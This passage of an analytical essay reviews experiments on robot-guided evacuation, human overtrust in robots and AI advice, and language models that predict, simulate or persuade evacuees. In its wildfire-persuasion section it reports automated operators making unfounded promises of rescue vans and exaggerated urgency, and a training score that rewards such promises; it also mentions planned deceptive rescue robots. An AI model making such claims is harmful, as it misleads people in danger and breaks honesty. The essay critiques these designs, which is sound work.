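But the experiment did not include the people for whom designers propose deception. No participant had a husband or child elsewhere in the building, so nobody had a strong reason to refuse. A mother who goes back for her child might ignore the robot completely, and the behaviour of students who were paid $10 can't show whether she would. The two people who stayed in the conference room are closer to a real problem, but they needed a reason to get up.

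Wagner and colleagues offer another interpretation, that people followed the robot because their judgement had failed under stress. They cite earlier research suggesting that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions, possibly because of stress hormones. They suggest that adrenaline might make people fix on the most obvious route and ignore the others. In his 2021 article on robot-guided evacuation, Wagner describes evacuees as "emotional, tense, confused, inattentive, pliable" and writes that fight-or-flight responses can impair judgement.

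According to the same article, these responses begin only when people believe they may be in danger. Several participants said they did not believe they were, so stress is a poor explanation for their behaviour. Participants did report a noticeable change in how confused they felt, which could have made them readier to accept directions, but people can be confused without being frightened. Some also stopped following the robot when its errors became obvious, so they were still using their judgement. Real fear might still have the effects that Wagner describes, but the experiment could not confirm this or rule it out because the fire frightened nobody very much.

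Even if he is right about stress, that would be a strange reason to give a machine more power over people. Someone who goes wherever a robot points doesn't need to be tricked or overruled, and she is in danger mainly when the robot is wrong. Asking for her agreement would not protect her from the robot's mistakes, because she resembles the person in the fire-door example who approves every closing. If the robot also lied to her, she would lose the information she needed to notice its mistakes.

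The team had set out to learn whether people would trust a rescue robot. After the results, Wagner told Georgia Tech that a more important question might now be how to stop people from trusting one too much.

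## Later experiments on following evacuation robots

In online simulations, members of the team behind the 2016 fire experiment repeatedly found that a single mistake by the robot, or a crowd running the other way, could make most participants ignore it. When researchers returned to a real building, about 95 per cent of participants again followed the robot. In most of these experiments, though, the robot pointed to a usable exit, so they tested compliance much more than overtrust.

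### One mistake in a virtual maze

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked online volunteers to find their way out of two office-like mazes, one after the other. Before each round, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot went straight to the exit, took a long way round, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. It behaved the same way in both rounds, but participants did not know this in advance.

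In one version, 106 participants could earn a bonus that shrank after 30 seconds. At first, 85 per cent chose the robot. It then guided 60 people badly, and 42 of them chose it again, although only about half of those 42 said they trusted it. Some were curious, and others thought a poor guide was better than no guide.

In the other version, 129 participants read that there was an emergency and that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. Only 70 per cent chose the robot at first. Many people said they had turned it down because they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. After a good first round, 29 out of 30 people chose the robot again, but after a bad one only about half of the 60 did. Whether the robot had wandered or stopped made no significant difference.

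The people who chose a failing robot again came closer to overtrust than anyone in the main 2016 study. The instructions said that about half of people survived without a robot, so choosing one again made sense only if it would probably do better next time. Neither robot did, since the wandering one took 90 seconds and the other never reached the exit. But at least 13 of these people gave curiosity as a reason, and few people would act on curiosity in a real fire.

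### Winning people back

Robinette, Howard and Wagner, in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), used a virtual test much like the 2016 experiment. Participants followed a robot to a meeting room, read that a fire alarm had gone off, and had 30 seconds to leave. The robot guided them towards an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Of the participants the robot had taken straight to the meeting room, 71 per cent followed it in the evacuation, compared with 24 per cent of those it had taken on a detour. In the physical 2016 experiment, all 26 people followed the robot, whether or not it had got lost earlier.

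The researchers then tried to restore trust in the robot with messages in a speech bubble above it. When shown during the emergency, an apology, a promise to do better or the words "This exit is closer" raised the proportion of people who followed the robot to about the same level as for a robot that had made no mistake. An apology or promise shown straight after the detour had no significant effect. The evidence that timing matters is firm only for promises, because early and late apologies did not differ significantly.

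The analysis of 319 people also excludes the 29 per cent who could not correctly identify the robot's message afterwards. A real building would contain such people, so the messages would probably work less well there.

The claim "This exit is closer" was false, because the two exits were about equally far away. Participants accepted it without checking, and with 30 seconds left they had almost no time to check. The experiment included no true reason for choosing the robot's exit, so it cannot show that a robot would need a false one.

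### The robot against a crowd

Mollik Nayyar and Alan Wagner, then at Pennsylvania State University, tested how people respond to an evacuation robot when others run the opposite way. For *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, they recruited 480 people online and divided them equally among eight conditions. A robot guided each participant to a virtual meeting room, either directly or in a figure of eight around an office. An emergency then began, and the participant had 40 seconds to find an exit. The robot directed everyone to the right, but in half the conditions computer-controlled people ran to the left.

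The researchers also compared two kinds of guidance. A "shepherding" robot led the participant all the way to the exit. In the "handoff" method, three stationary robots stood along the route, each pointing the way to the next. The percentages who followed were:

| Situation | One robot leading the way | Robots only pointing |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75 | 27 |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60 | 19 |
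| No earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | 45 | 2 |
| Earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | 12 | 3 |

The leading robot's mistake reduced the share of participants who followed it by 33 percentage points with a crowd present and by 15 points without one, though the smaller drop could be chance in groups of 60. The participants had evidently noticed that the robot was a poor guide, but many stopped following it only when they had someone else to follow. This could also help explain why the mistake made no difference in the 2016 fire, where each participant was alone with the robot.

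When the robots only pointed to a different exit from the one the crowd was taking, nearly 90 per cent of participants followed the crowd. Participants could see neither exit from where they stood, so the crowd's direction was useful information and following it was reasonable, as following strangers in smoke can be. The two exits were equally far away, so neither choice was wrong.

The 2016 robot also stood and pointed during the fire, so its closest virtual counterparts are the pointing robots without a crowd, which 27 and 19 per cent of people followed. The gap between the virtual results and those in the real building is therefore even wider than it appears from the better-known 75 per cent figure.

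### Giving people a reason

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues had a robot display a message in the situation where it was hardest to get people to follow it, when the robot had already made a mistake and a crowd was going the other way. They assigned 60 people to each wording of the message and took the result for a robot with no message from the earlier experiment.

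| Message | Followed the robot (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| An invitation to follow | 22 |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25 |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32 |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44 |

The wording about the closest exit attracted twice as many followers as the bare invitation, a statistically significant difference. With that wording, almost as many people followed the robot as followed the crowd. A much longer explanation describing the robot's camera and its knowledge of the building persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

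The researchers had expected even an empty reason to help, because an older psychology experiment had found that people grant requests more often when they hear something that merely sounds like a reason. "Because I am a robot" gave participants no useful information, and the small rise it produced could be chance. But the most effective message did not give a valid reason either, because the robot's exit was no closer than the crowd's. This result fits Nayyar and colleagues' warning that incorrect explanations may persuade people as well as correct ones do.

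Participants' accounts did not reliably match what they did. Across the four messages, 47 per cent said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only about 31 per cent ended up in the corridor to its exit. Some may have started following the robot and then changed their minds, as people did in the earlier crowd experiment, according to its movement maps.

### In a real building again

The pandemic delayed the group's physical experiments, which it eventually reported in *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation*. The group tested 112 people, some alone and some in groups, with either a single robot that led them or several that pointed the way. Overall, 95.28 per cent followed the robots' guidance to a distant, less familiar exit.

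A related paper, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), describes the procedure for people who took part alone. Each volunteer received $50 and knew that the study involved a robot but not that there would be an emergency. A remotely operated robot led the volunteer to a cubicle to read an article. Four minutes later, an experimenter set off the smoke alarms, and the robot turned and gestured towards the door of the room. The volunteer could follow it or leave through the door they had come in by, which was closer. Both exits had signs.

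The reported percentage does not fit 112 people, since 107 followers would be 95.5 per cent and 106 would be 94.6. It does fit 101 out of 106, so the researchers probably left a few people out of the calculation. In that case only five people did not follow. Two of the 14 people who were alone with a leading robot did not follow it, so they may be two of the five.

Groups make the overall figure harder to interpret. If one member of a group of four follows the robot and the others follow that person, the group has made closer to one independent decision than four. The high rate could then be due as much to people staying together as to their trust in the robot.

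People took about as long to set off in every condition, but evacuations were faster overall with several robots. In the online experiment, pointing robots had done far worse than leading ones because only 27 per cent of people followed them. So few people in the building refused to follow the robots that the pointing robots there must have persuaded a much larger share. This matters to engineers because a robot that drives to a fixed spot and points is much easier to build than one that leads people through a burning building.

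### Why the screen and the building disagree

In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner reports that people understood directions about equally well whether the robot was virtual, filmed or physically present.

People may follow a physical robot partly out of politeness, as they may have in the 2016 fire. Robinette and colleagues compare their maze results with other groups' experiments, in which people carried out strange requests from a physical robot, in one case even after it had made errors. They suggest that their own participants were focused on survival, but add that the other experiments, unlike theirs, took place in the real world.

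The online procedures also made it easier to refuse the robot's guidance. In the maze, participants had to decide before each round whether they wanted the robot. In the trust-repair study, participants read that they could take any path. Immediately before the emergency, participants in both that study and the crowd experiment were asked how well the robot had guided them, which would have reminded them of its mistake. The volunteers in the building spent that time reading an article.

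*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* provides the best evidence on this question. In a preregistered study, the researchers repeated a physical robot evacuation in a virtual copy of the building. People's choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot were all close to those in the physical experiment. A robot therefore doesn't have to be physically present for people to follow it, and politeness towards a machine in the same hallway cannot be the whole explanation. The difference from the crowd experiment may come from how immersive the virtual world is or from what participants are asked to do there. Repeating the crowd experiment in virtual reality would help to separate the two.

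Close agreement between two staged emergencies is a good reason to use the cheaper one, but it doesn't show that either resembles a real fire.

### What other groups have tested

Few other groups have run such experiments. Wagner's review describes a trial by Boukas and colleagues in which a real robot guided people during a simulated evacuation. The robot improved evacuation times, although only about 12 per cent of the evacuees followed it.

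A robot can relieve a crowded exit without everyone following it, so this figure is less of a failure than it looks beside 95 per cent. Suppose 100 people are queuing at a door that lets one person through each second, and another door is unused. If a robot sends 12 of them to the other door, the hall empties in 88 seconds instead of 100, whereas sending all 100 would only move the queue.

*Nudging or Waiting?* (Hu, Ryu and colleagues, 2023) studied people who had a reason to stay. Its 20 participants had three minutes to get out of a simulated school full of smoke. They could also earn a bonus by collecting items, each worth more than the last, from 5 cents for the first to 95 cents for the tenth. Anyone who did not get out in time lost the whole bonus. A "nudging" robot set off for the exit at once and came back if it lost sight of the participant. A "waiting" robot stayed close until the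 participant asked to leave.

In the first round, the nudging robot got people out more effectively, and the waiting robot caused more mental effort and more physical conflicts. In the second round, on a different route, the nudging robot no longer had an advantage, and participants liked the waiting robot as much as the nudging robot or slightly more. These results are tentative because only about ten of the 20 participants used each robot in a round.

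Hu and colleagues justify the nudging robot partly by saying that people may panic while robots could judge risks more rationally. Their experiment did not test that claim, because participants had a rational reason to stay behind: the researchers paid them to. Participants' familiarity with the task was what changed between rounds. If the result holds up, it supports a robot that leads newcomers and waits for people who know what they are doing, and a designer could reach that conclusion without assuming that anyone panics.

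Other researchers have studied how robots can avoid getting in the way. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), a virtual evacuation study at the University of Bristol, compared ways for several robots to make room for evacuees, such as moving into recesses along the corridor. The researchers recorded people's movements and asked them how obstructive the robots had seemed. A building with many delivery or cleaning robots would need such a strategy even if none of the robots guided evacuees.

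### When the robot was actually wrong

Most of the experiments cannot show much overtrust, because the robot's directions in the emergency were harmless.

| Experiment | Robot's earlier conduct | Where it led in the emergency | What following it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual maze | Failed in the first round | Failed again | Overtrust, apart from people who were curious |
| Trust repair | Made a detour | To an exit as near as the marked one | Mostly compliance |
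| Crowd | Direct in half the conditions, a detour in the rest | To an exit as near as the crowd's | Mostly compliance |
| Explanations | Made a detour | To an exit as near as the crowd's | Compliance, partly with a false claim |
| Physical study, people alone | Guided them correctly | To a real but more distant exit | Compliance |

A high rate of following is not necessarily alarming. In the experiment in the last row, the robot had given people no reason to doubt it and, as in 2016, led them to a real exit. If the robot's directions are correct, an engineer could take the 95 per cent as good news.

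Wagner and the psychologist Colin Holbrook have built a harsher test in virtual reality, which they and their colleagues describe in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022). A robot gives participants a tour of a university building, plainly loses its way twice, and then guides them during a fire or a shooting, leading them away from clearly marked exits. Beforehand, participants practise leaving another building by an exit of their choice, so they know they do not need the robot.

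*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) uses a shooting scenario. The robot recommends hiding and finally heads for a distant exit near the gunman, while other people have escaped through exits close by. A comparison group sees the robot announce an emergency and switch itself off. This group is needed because some people would hide without the robot's advice. If 40 per cent hid without the advice and 60 per cent with it, the robot would account for only 20 percentage points.

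Holbrook and colleagues were also adding a suit that delivers electrical stimulation, so that a simulated injury would hurt. They report that participants took the shooting seriously. However, the 2023 paper gives no figures for how many people followed the robot, so the experiment best suited to measuring overtrust had not yet shown how common it is.

### Predicting an evacuee's next step

Nayyar and colleagues also used the physical experiment to build a model of how people move behind a robot. Cameras in the hallways recorded the 14 volunteers who were alone with a leading robot. Software located each person's left ankle in the video and converted its location into a position on the floor. A machine-learning program learned to predict each person's position from the positions of the person and the robot a quarter of a second earlier.

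The researchers trained the program on all but one of the usable recordings, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each recording. The average error was about 10 centimetres. They call it "a shocking result" that the program worked so well for people who were not in its training data, since one might expect an evacuation to be chaotic.

The result is less surprising than it seems, because the error is a third of the distance travelled. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 30 centimetres in a quarter of a second. Everyone also took the same route through the same building. The paper does not compare the program with a simple rule, such as assuming that a person will keep the same speed and direction, which might have done nearly as well. When the researchers applied the model to a simulated building with a different layout, the average error rose to 6.7 metres, enough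 to put a person in the wrong corridor.

The model also predicts only how followers walk, leaving out the most important decision, whether to follow the robot at all. The researchers could not use the recordings of the two people who did not follow it, so they trained the program on the 12 who did. Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, suggest using such models to estimate how long it would take to empty a school. If 2 in 14 people there did not follow, an estimate for 400 people would leave out about 57, perhaps including a parent who went to look for a child.

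The same workshop paper describes plans to record how people react when the robot changes direction, leads them through a closed door, or directs them while actors ignore it. These recordings would be more useful than smoother movement tracks from people who comply, because they would show people deciding whether to follow the robot.

### What the designers believe about evacuees

Designers of guide robots have written about panic more often than they have relied on it in their designs. In 2011, Robinette and Howard proposed a "model of human panic behavior", but the people in their simulation hardly panic. Members of close groups look for one another first, even if that means passing an exit. Otherwise, people head for an exit, a robot or other people, and they move at random only when they can see none of these. Robinette and Howard gave panic the lowest priority because Sime had found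 it uncommon.

Another assumption, which had more influence on the result, was that everyone who saw a robot but no exit would go towards the robot, except people still looking for their group. With that rule, the robots unsurprisingly got many more people out of the simulated building. If the simulated people had behaved like those who watched robots point on a screen, most would have ignored the robots.

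*Human Mobility Modeling for Robot-Assisted Evacuation in Complex Indoor Environments* (2016), from a different group, models panic spreading through a crowd, but uses "panic" to mean people's perception of the threat, which is much milder than a loss of reason.

Wagner's group has described evacuees in ways that are hard to reconcile. The paper on the crowd experiment says panic is rare, and Nayyar, Paik and colleagues write that "Few, if any, panic or react irrationally". In the same year, Nayyar and Wagner wrote that people do not always react rationally in an emergency and may freeze or "blindly comply with obviously incorrect information". Wagner's 2021 review calls evacuees "pliable" and says they react to a robot "without consideration of its performance".

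Some of this is consistent, since a calm person can still be too compliant. But the group's data contradict the claim about performance. When participants could follow a crowd instead, the leading robot's earlier mistake reduced following from 45 to 12 per cent, so they did consider its performance, at least when they had an alternative.

Later papers also make the evidence for overtrust sound stronger than it is. Wagner and colleagues write that people tend to follow a robot "regardless of the prior mistakes it has made", citing the 2016 experiment and the explanations study, but in the latter only 12 per cent followed the robot when it gave no message. Holbrook and colleagues cite the explanations study as a real-world simulation in which people followed robots towards obvious danger, but it took place online and the robot led to a usable exit.

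These beliefs affect how a robot treats people. Wagner's review recommends that evacuation robots keep interactions short and avoid question-and-answer sessions. The experiment on message length supports keeping messages short. But if people can't ask why a robot reports a stairwell as clear, they have one less way to discover that the report has no basis.

Nayyar and Wagner also suggest that a robot may need to "feint" collisions to make people move out of its way. This small deception would probably be harmless in an empty corridor, but in a packed stairwell somebody could fall while trying to dodge the robot.

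## Language models that predict or persuade people in emergencies

Researchers are using language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict who will flee a wildfire, simulate people in evacuations, and persuade reluctant residents to leave. These models tend to predict that people will make more rational choices than they actually make, which is the opposite of the panic theory's mistake.

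### Predicting what people will choose

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on up to 9,831 choices between gambles. At least 15 people had already answered each question, so the researchers knew what share had picked each option. They compared the models' predictions with these answers and with the simple rule of taking whichever option pays more on average.

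When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94, whereas people's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48. The predictions typically missed the share of people choosing an option by about 40 percentage points, partly because the model gave one answer for everybody. If 60 per cent of people take the safe option, predicting that everyone will take it is right about the majority but still 40 points off. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were erratic, and GPT-4 Turbo's sometimes ignored the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's real choices than its predictions about people had been.

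"Rational" here has the narrow meaning of choosing whatever gives the highest average winnings. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 50% chance of $11, which averages $5.50, breaks this rule, but few would call that person foolish. The study therefore shows that people do not simply follow the rule, which is a much weaker claim than that they cannot reason.

People also overestimate how rational others are. In a second experiment, the models judged how strongly different choices between bags of sweets showed that someone liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges, who also treated the chooser as almost perfectly rational. In a wildfire, a model that interprets behaviour this way might wrongly infer that a woman who stays at home values her house above her safety, when she has not heard how close the fire is.

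### Whether newer models repeat the error

Newer models mostly follow the rule more closely in their own choices. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens and a smaller sum for certain. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, close to its average payoff of 10. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared models with 360 people and found that the leading reasoning models followed the rule almost exactly, while the people did not. However, the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, which probably made the difference clearer.

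These studies measure what models choose for themselves. A model could follow the rule and still predict correctly that people won't.

A guessing game called the beauty contest is a more direct test, because a player has to predict what the others will do. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, often two thirds. If the others average 50, the best choice is about 33. If they all work that out and pick 33, the best choice is 22, and so on down to 0. Few people reason that far. If the others average 33, a player who assumes they are perfectly logical and picks 0 will lose to someone who picks 22.

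Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, found that most of the 2024 models they tested picked lower numbers than people do. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, the published version added newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4, and again found that models overrated their opponents. Alekseenko and colleagues also cite an experiment in which players under stress chose higher numbers, which suggests that they reasoned fewer steps ahead. If people also reason fewer steps ahead in emergencies, a model that overrates calm people will overrate frightened people even more.

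The evidence on the latest models is mixed. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, play the beauty contest against records of human players. None won more than 17 per cent of its games, but how good that score is depends on the size of the group, and a player can lose by either underrating or overrating opponents. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answer more like people on tasks about preferences, but often answer rationally on tasks about beliefs. Models from 2025 still made the error, but it is unclear how far the models of late 2026 do so when they predict other people's choices.

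### Forecasting who will leave a wildfire

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceptions to Decisions*, built FLARE, a system that predicts whether a particular resident evacuated. They checked it against surveys of people who lived through the 2018 Carr Fire and the 2019 Kincade Fire in California, and the 2021 Marshall Fire in Colorado. The Kincade survey had 270 usable responses and the Marshall survey had 334. The paper gives the figure for the Carr survey as both 284 and 500.

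FLARE starts by selecting the survey answers that best predict how people judge danger. A language model then summarises first how likely the resident thought injury or death was, then how much risk they saw to the home and neighbourhood. It combines these summaries with facts such as whether officials had ordered an evacuation, looks up similar cases that it previously got wrong, and answers yes or no.

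The published prompts do not mention panic. Two begin by telling the model it is "an expert at rational reasoning". The phrase describes the model, not the resident, but it could still encourage the error that Liu and colleagues found. FLARE's estimates of how people felt were indeed too moderate. When residents rated the risk at 5, the top of the scale, the model usually estimated 3. Chen and colleagues point out that these extreme perceptions often drive the decision to leave.

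The best version of FLARE, which used Claude 3.5, correctly predicted whether a resident would leave in 89.5 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-4o on its own and 73 per cent for a conventional statistical model. About three quarters of the residents had left, so predicting that everybody would leave would have been about as accurate as either alternative. FLARE improved on that by about 15 percentage points.

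FLARE was less accurate on an unfamiliar fire. After training on the Marshall Fire, it correctly predicted what 76.5 per cent of people did in the Kincade Fire, while predicting that everyone would leave would have been right for 80 per cent. FLARE's forecast might still be more useful, because it identified 87 per cent of the people who stayed, and the other forecast identified none. However, more than half of the people it predicted would stay had left. The county could probably accept that many false alarms if it used the forecast to decide whose doors to knock on.

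All three surveys took place at least four months after the fires, so people may have remembered their fear differently. The survey answers would also be unavailable while a fire was approaching. FLARE can explain real decisions after the event, but the paper reports no forecast made during a fire.

### Simulated evacuees

Language models can also simulate the evacuees, whom older crowd models represent as particles moved by forces. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, a 2025 design study, describes a simulation of about 13,000 people at a university's graduation ceremony. GPT-4.1 made their decisions, and ordinary software moved them. After a bomb threat, some hurried to the exits, some tried to rejoin their families and some expressed fear. The designers had given them roles, goals and relationships, so the search for relatives was partly built in. Still, including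 these relationships makes the simulation more realistic than the many crowd models in which nobody has a companion.

*LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (2026) gave each simulated person a personality. "Neurotic" characters were more prone to panic, and conscientious ones followed instructions more consistently. Language models are trained on many descriptions of neurotic characters, so this panic reflects what the model associates with the label and is not evidence about how anxious people behave in a fire. The paper lists checking the simulation against real evacuations as future work.

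Other experiments show that a prompt can easily produce irrational behaviour. One prompt in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) told the model to lean towards "intuitive, sometimes irrational judgments". *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that one way of inducing fear in models often made them extremely averse to risk, with some almost never gambling, while another had more gradual effects. The amount of fear in such a simulation therefore depends heavily on the programmer's choice of method.

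Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling*, simulated a crowd in a public plaza with a moving threat. In the simulation, 89.5 per cent of the people who knew of a usable exit got out, compared with 1.05 per cent of those who did not. This result fits the disaster research on the importance of information but supports it only weakly, because a simulated person who knows of no exit has little chance of finding one.

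A simulated crowd can also be too uniform. Huang and colleagues found that the leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53 to 70 per cent of the spread in human answers, measured by standard deviation. Suppose people take 15 minutes on average to leave, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes and a bell-shaped distribution. Out of 10,000 people, about 230 would still be inside after 35 minutes. A simulation with the same average but a standard deviation of 6 minutes would show only about 4 still inside, so planners would overlook nearly everyone who needed help.

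### Talking residents into leaving

A fire department may not have enough staff to call everyone in the path of a wildfire. In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) built an automated operator that contacts residents and tries to persuade them to leave. It has several persuasion strategies, each based on how human operators dealt with one fictional resident. At each turn, it uses past conversations to estimate which strategy is most likely to succeed, and a language model writes the reply. In training, a conversation scores 1 if the resident agrees to leave and 0 otherwise.

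Most of the ten fictional residents have the ordinary reasons for delay that researchers find in real disasters, and none is panicking. Bob is busy with work and thinks he has time. Lindsay is babysitting and worries about leaving without the parents' approval. Mary is 77, cannot drive and has a dog. Ross's van has broken down with elderly passengers aboard. Michelle believes her house is well prepared.

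Zhang and colleagues compared DiPS with a plain language model and with one that could draw on examples from earlier conversations. The table shows how many conversations ended in agreement to leave.

| Operator | First simulation | People playing residents | Improved simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 23 of 30 | 42 of 54 | 44 of 50 |
| Model with examples | 21 of 30 | 35 of 54 | 39 of 50 |
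| DiPS | 17 of 30 | 44 of 54 | 45 or 46 of 50 |

DiPS did worst in the first simulation and best in the other two tests, but with human participants it beat the plain model by only two conversations. That margin is uncertain because the paper reports an overall rate of 92 per cent, while its rates for individual residents average 90 per cent. The results with human participants also exclude Michelle, the hardest resident to persuade in the simulations.

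Agreement was also easier to get than it would be in a fire. The prompt for the simulated residents told them to agree once the operator had addressed their concerns. The human participants' homes were not at risk, and they did not have to go anywhere after agreeing. The paper reports no trial with residents facing a real fire.

In an earlier study, human operators persuaded the four residents common to both studies in 89 per cent of conversations, compared with 72 per cent for the automated operators. The comparison is imperfect because experimenters played the residents in the earlier study. The strongest evidence of a difference came from Ross, who agreed in 27 of 29 conversations with human operators but in only 9 of 18 with automated ones. In one example, a human operator promptly sent him a vehicle. The plain model kept telling him to evacuate, although he had explained that the van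 had stopped and that his passengers used walkers and wheelchairs. No persuasion strategy would have helped him without a vehicle.

### Reasons and empty promises

The published prompts ask for a calm, professional tone, and the one for DiPS also tells the model to use only information from the conversation. None of them tells the operator to lie or exaggerate, but the sample conversations contain claims the operator had no evidence for. The plain model told Mary that a van would arrive within 20 minutes. DiPS promised Ross help in 15 to 20 minutes and advised him to wait in the van with the doors locked. The model with examples told Bob that the fire was "gaining ground quickly" and that there were no delays in the evacuation.

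These statements harmed nobody because the fire was fictional. In a real fire, an operator set up this way would be giving people made-up claims about both the urgency and the rescue. The designers of the deceptive rescue robot planned its lies and had experts score them, but nobody planned the false promises here, and they might go unnoticed.

The scoring also encourages such promises. Suppose 100 people like Mary need transport and no van is certain to be free. If the operator admits this and suggests asking a neighbour, perhaps 60 agree and all of them get out. If it promises a van, perhaps 90 agree, but vans reach only 45 of them and the rest are left waiting. The training score would favour the promise, 90 to 60, even though it left 15 more people in danger. The labelling instructions partly address this problem by classing a resident who is waiting for promised help as "maybe", but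 the human raters still counted the conversations with Mary and Ross as successes.

An operator gives a reason when it tells a resident something true and relevant to the decision and leaves the resident free to weigh it. "The fire could reach your road within the hour" is a reason if the forecast supports it, however frightening it sounds, but it is manipulation if the operator made it up to hurry the resident. How urgent or gentle a message sounds therefore doesn't by itself show whether it is manipulative.

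Tailoring the message to the person is harder to classify. Mary cannot drive, so talking to her about transport addresses her concern. In one simulated test, the strategy based on Ross succeeded in all 25 conversations with five of the residents, including Mary, but in only 7 of 25 with the other five. This suggests that a strategy works when it fits what the person needs, though the simulated residents had instructions to respond that way. It would be different if the system learned that lonely people give in to flattery and flattered them. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the message would still persuade someone who knew why the system had chosen it. Mary would not mind learning that the operator mentioned a van because she can't drive, unless the van did not exist.

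Zhang and colleagues took their scenario from a simulation in which the operator also controlled a vehicle, so a promise of transport could be true. They hope to return to that full version, with spoken conversations and an advancing fire. An operator linked to the dispatcher could be designed to offer a van only when one was available, and its designers could score it by how many people got out.

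## Designing human oversight for people who overtrust machines

A dispatcher reading an automated operator's messages could stop it from promising a van that does not exist, and a guard watching a guide robot could stop it from sending people into a dark room. These checks work only if the person sometimes overrules the machine. In a recent experiment on simulated drone strikes, most people deferred to a machine whose advice was random. Designers have several remedies, but few are supported by much evidence from emergencies. The European Union's AI Act names the problem of overtrust, but its requirements for addressing it do not yet apply.

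### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemies from civilians. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After a robot agreed or disagreed, they answered and rated their confidence again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

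The robot disagreed with participants in half the rounds, whatever the right answer was, and did not analyse the photographs. The researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and participants said they took the task seriously. The first experiment used students and a life-size humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. The second took place online, with three virtual robots.

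| Result (per cent) | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1 | 65.0 |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3 | 67.3 |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8 | 41.3 |
| Went against their first answer in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9 | 66.7 |

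The robot reduced participants' accuracy only when it disagreed with them. Across all laboratory rounds, their accuracy fell from 72 to about 63 per cent.

The robot's appearance made little difference. People deferred to the projected robot as often as to the physical one. Online, people changed 65 per cent of their answers when a plain machine gave its opinion in a text box, and 68 or 69 per cent when the machine talked. Designers therefore cannot expect to solve overtrust by making a robot less humanlike.

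Participants kept some of their own judgement. The laboratory figures imply that, when the robot disagreed, people changed about 53 per cent of their correct answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the online experiment gives 70 and 62 per cent, which conflicts with the researchers' report that people there were also less likely to change correct answers. The difference between correct and wrong answers is therefore uncertain. In both experiments, people were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

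Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that participants could have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. But 12 rounds gave them little evidence of that. Suppose a participant is right 72 per cent of the time. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with her in about four of the 12 rounds, and a random one in about six. Exactly six disagreements are only about twice as likely with the random robot as with the accurate one.

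The people who changed their answers in the laboratory had also been unsure to begin with. Their average confidence in their first answer was 49, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. People who think they are guessing lose nothing by taking advice from someone who might know better.

Participants had no reason to think that the robot knew better than they did. They never learned whether an answer was right, yet the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Those who considered it more intelligent deferred to it more often. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a similar finding from a study of real and synthetic faces, where people with a positive view of AI seemed to be at greater risk of being misled by it. The mistake in the drone task was to assume that the robot was competent,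 since deferring to it was sensible given that assumption.

Haste clearly leaves people less time to check a machine's advice, but it is less clear whether it also makes them more deferential. The photographs appeared only briefly, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer, and the researchers say the task was not particularly stressful. They suspect that combat, medical triage and evacuations would make people trust machines more, because it takes mental effort not to treat a machine as a person. In the virtual maze experiments, however, fewer people chose the robot when they had 60 seconds to survive than when they were playing for a bonus.

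### Telling people that the machine may be wrong

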